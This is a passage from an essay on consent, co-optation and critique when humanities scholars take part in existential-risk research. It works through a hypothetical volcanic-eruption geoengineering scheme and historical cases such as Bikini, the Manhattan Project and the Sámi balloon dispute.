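People who hold each of these positions can judge a specific case, the lecture on triggering volcanic eruptions that Schuster and Woods criticised in their interview with The Good Robot. They thought the people who live beside the volcanoes should have been the first to guide such thinking.

A large volcanic eruption can cool the planet because it throws sulphur dioxide high into the atmosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for more than a year after it erupted in 1991. The droplets then fell out of the air, so anyone who wanted lasting cooling would have to cause another large eruption every year or two. Pinatubo's eruption also killed more than 800 people, many of them through disease in evacuation camps, and forced some 20,000 of the Aeta, an Indigenous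 people, to leave their homes on the volcano's slopes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that triggering an eruption would prevent 100,000 deaths from heat worldwide and kill 2,000 of an island's 10,000 residents.

100,000 − 2,000 = 98,000 lives saved

| Group | Change in each person's chance of dying |
|---|---|
| Islanders | Up by 1 in 5 |
| Everyone else (about 8 billion people) | Down by about 1 in 80,000 |

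A scholar who followed Schuster and Woods's advice on calculation would accept the total and insist on printing the table beside it. The figures are not enough to decide what to do, but they make it very hard to call the eruption a benefit to humanity without saying who would be harmed by it.

Colebrook's refusal helps the islanders less. Someone who shares her view could usefully ask which way of life the eruption would preserve, since it might be one in which rich countries go on burning oil. But the islanders object to the plan mainly because they want to survive on their island, and a critic who has given up survival as an aim can't make that objection for them.

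Schuster's separate practice would start with a conversation on the island before anyone designed anything, and recent events suggest this can matter. CASTAC (2024), a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, mentions opposition to geoengineering experiments planned without the consent of the local Sámi. Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021. The first flight would only have tested equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council objected, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Risse (2023), writing as director of Harvard's own human rights centre, discussed the dispute in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change: Harvard University vs. Indigenous Voices*.

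An objection of this kind stops only people who are willing to listen. In February 2023 two balloons launched from Reno, Nevada, released sulphur dioxide on their way to northern California. *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent* (Beaumont, 2024) reports that this "move fast, break things" approach raised questions about tribal authority. The amount of gas was far too small to affect the climate, but the launch showed that a private group could act before anyone had agreed on whose consent it should seek.

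People can also say yes because they feel unable to refuse. In February 1946 an American commodore asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini to leave their atoll for a while so that the United States could test atomic bombs. He told them that the tests were "for the good of mankind", and their chief agreed to leave. The navy making the request had just defeated Japan and now governed the islanders. Their community has never been able to return for good. On many volcanic islands, the government that could legally give permission also descends from one that took the land without asking. Consultation means little unless the people consulted can stop the project, get advice from people who don't work for its planners, and withdraw their agreement later.

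Existential risk researchers have themselves studied the ethics of volcano geoengineering. *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Mani, Cassidy and Sandberg, 2023) defines it as altering volcanoes or their eruptions, either to exploit them or to make them less dangerous. The definition covers projects that islanders might welcome. In 1973, for example, Icelanders pumped seawater onto advancing lava on the island of Heimaey and helped to save their harbour. In a conference summary, Mani and colleagues conclude that the risks and uncertainties are too great to justify volcano geoengineering in the short term, but that there is a strong ethical case for research. They also propose rules for anyone who might one day attempt volcano geoengineering.

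Supporters of participation hope for this kind of result, in which people inside the field examined an alarming idea and advised against using it for now. The critics can still object that research prepares the way for use. According to CASTAC, the dangers that scholars of geoengineering governance have identified include technological "lock-in", where institutions find it hard to give up a technology once they have invested in it. Computer models and studies of past eruptions carry little risk of lock-in, but drilling into a volcano does carry that risk. Drilling also needs the consent of the people who live there, even if the drillers call it research.

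Demanding consent from everyone whom the cooling would affect raises a different problem. Cooling of this kind can reduce rainfall in distant countries. If twenty countries each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so a rule of unanimity would block most projects, including good ones. Nobody consented to global warming either. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can sometimes override a refusal.

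Even if they are right, their principle would probably not justify the eruption. Overriding a refusal is hardest to defend when there is a less harmful way to reach the same end, and aircraft could release sulphur dioxide at high altitude without burying a village. Planners would still owe a justification to farmers who might lose their rain. But the islanders could refuse the eruption without blocking every attempt to cool the planet, so there is little reason to override them.

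### Co-optation, independence and competence

Scholars who keep their distance often fear co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its critics and carries on as before. In 1990 the directors of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, set aside 3 per cent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and later raised this to 5 per cent. Critics suspected that the money bought respectability, since the ethicists had no power to stop or redirect the science. The programme's working group did help to write recommendations against genetic discrimination by health insurers in 1995, and Congress passed a law against it in 2008. But the ethicists changed only how others could use the results, not which research the scientists did.

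Humanities scholars invited to join a risk project can judge the offer by how much influence it would give them. Historians have some influence if they can alter the project's question, publish a dissent and see the data. If their job is to write an ethics chapter after the others have finished, they do more to legitimize the project than to shape it.

Sometimes joining a project would wrong the people under study, however much influence it gave the scholar. From 2007 the United States Army sent anthropologists and other social scientists into Iraq and Afghanistan with its combat units to advise on local society. The American Anthropological Association's board objected, partly because villagers could not freely refuse an interview with someone who had arrived with armed soldiers. The same reasoning would apply to a scholar who collected islanders' consent for a team that had already decided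 to drill.

People can take part in a project and still criticize it, either from inside or after leaving. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, and later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His time on the project gave him knowledge and authority that an outsider would have lacked. In June 1945 a committee of scientists still working on the project in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, but the government used it without a demonstration. People who take part should therefore decide beforehand what would make them leave, because their advice may stop being welcome when it becomes inconvenient.

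Rotblat's decision also bears on responsibility. Scholars who help to plan a project share the blame if it does harm, but those who refuse may share some too if their knowledge would have prevented it. Participants often argue that someone worse would replace them if they left. This is sometimes true, but almost anyone can say it, and it is hard to check. A scholar who relies on this argument should be able to name a decision that turned out differently because of their presence.

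Scientists most often object that humanities scholars lack technical competence, and the objection has some force. Wallace discusses a letter in which the insurer State Farm told the literary critic Frances Ferguson that her policy did not cover losses from a nuclear accident. Ferguson took this as a failure to imagine the unthinkable. Wallace replies that the company imagined the accident well enough and didn't want to pay for it, and she connects the letter with Beck's view that modern dangers exceed the limits of insurance. Neither critic mentions an ordinary legal reason for the exclusion. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear operators to carry separate cover for harm to the public, so home insurers routinely exclude nuclear accidents. The letter is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of imagination or insurance than either critic supposed.

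But people can learn to discuss a science without practising it. The sociologist Harry Collins spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins as the physicist. Collins could not have built a detector, but he understood the subject well enough to follow its arguments. A historian who joined a volcano project would need a similar understanding, which would take longer than a workshop to acquire.

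The demand for competence also applies to scientists. When existential risk researchers write about Easter Island, genocide or the recovery of a conquered people, they are making historical claims, which they cannot check with a model of the atmosphere, however good it is.

### What critique can still do

Each side can accuse the other of complicity. *Hope after 'the end of the world'* (Bargués, Chandler and colleagues, 2023) describes such a quarrel in political theory. "Anthropocene thinkers" such as Anna Tsing, Timothy Morton and Bruno Latour want to stop treating humans as masters of a passive nature. They suspect the older critical theory of sharing the human-centred outlook that led to mass extinction. Critical theorists reply that anyone who celebrates an unstable, interconnected world without asking hard questions about power is serving modern capitalism.

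A charge of complicity can't help scholars choose between criticising and stopping if it applies to both. The same problem arises in risk research, where a historian may lend respectability to a bad project by joining it or leave it uncorrected by staying away. To decide which is better, we need to know what the project would do and what difference the historian would make.

In 2004 Latour asked whether critique had "run out of steam". One of his worries was that opponents of climate policy had learned to exploit scientific uncertainty much as critics of science did. He wanted scholars to keep examining how people produce facts, but to do it to protect what matters to them. Beck's followers face the same danger, because a company that wants to avoid regulation can quote their doubts about expert predictions. Wallace answers that uncertainty about a chemical can be a reason to restrict it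 as a precaution, as well as a reason to wait.

Bargués and colleagues think the two sides in political theory have more in common than they admit. Adorno and Arendt believed the Holocaust destroyed the framework in which people had understood progress, and Anthropocene thinkers say something similar about climate change and extinction. Both groups hold that a world has already ended and ask how to go on living. Both find hope in present possibilities that the usual ways of thinking conceal. Arendt saw Walter Benjamin as a pearl diver who brought up fragments of a broken tradition for new uses. Tsing looks for mushrooms in forests that loggers have ruined and studies the people who make a living picking them.

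On this account, critique can still help people notice options that a plan leaves out. The planners of a volcano project might give their sponsors only two options, triggering an eruption or letting the planet overheat. A critic could ask why they left out faster cuts in emissions, or help for people to leave the hottest places, and whether islanders have suggested anything else.

Bargués and colleagues weaken their case by treating modern reason as a single thing that has failed. They say that the old framework "constitutes the problem itself", but scientists working within that framework discovered the warming and can measure whether a remedy is working. Hope, as they describe it, also gives us no way to identify which of the neglected options would cool a city by next summer. Someone would have to compare those options, which an engineer and a historian would probably do better together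 than alone.
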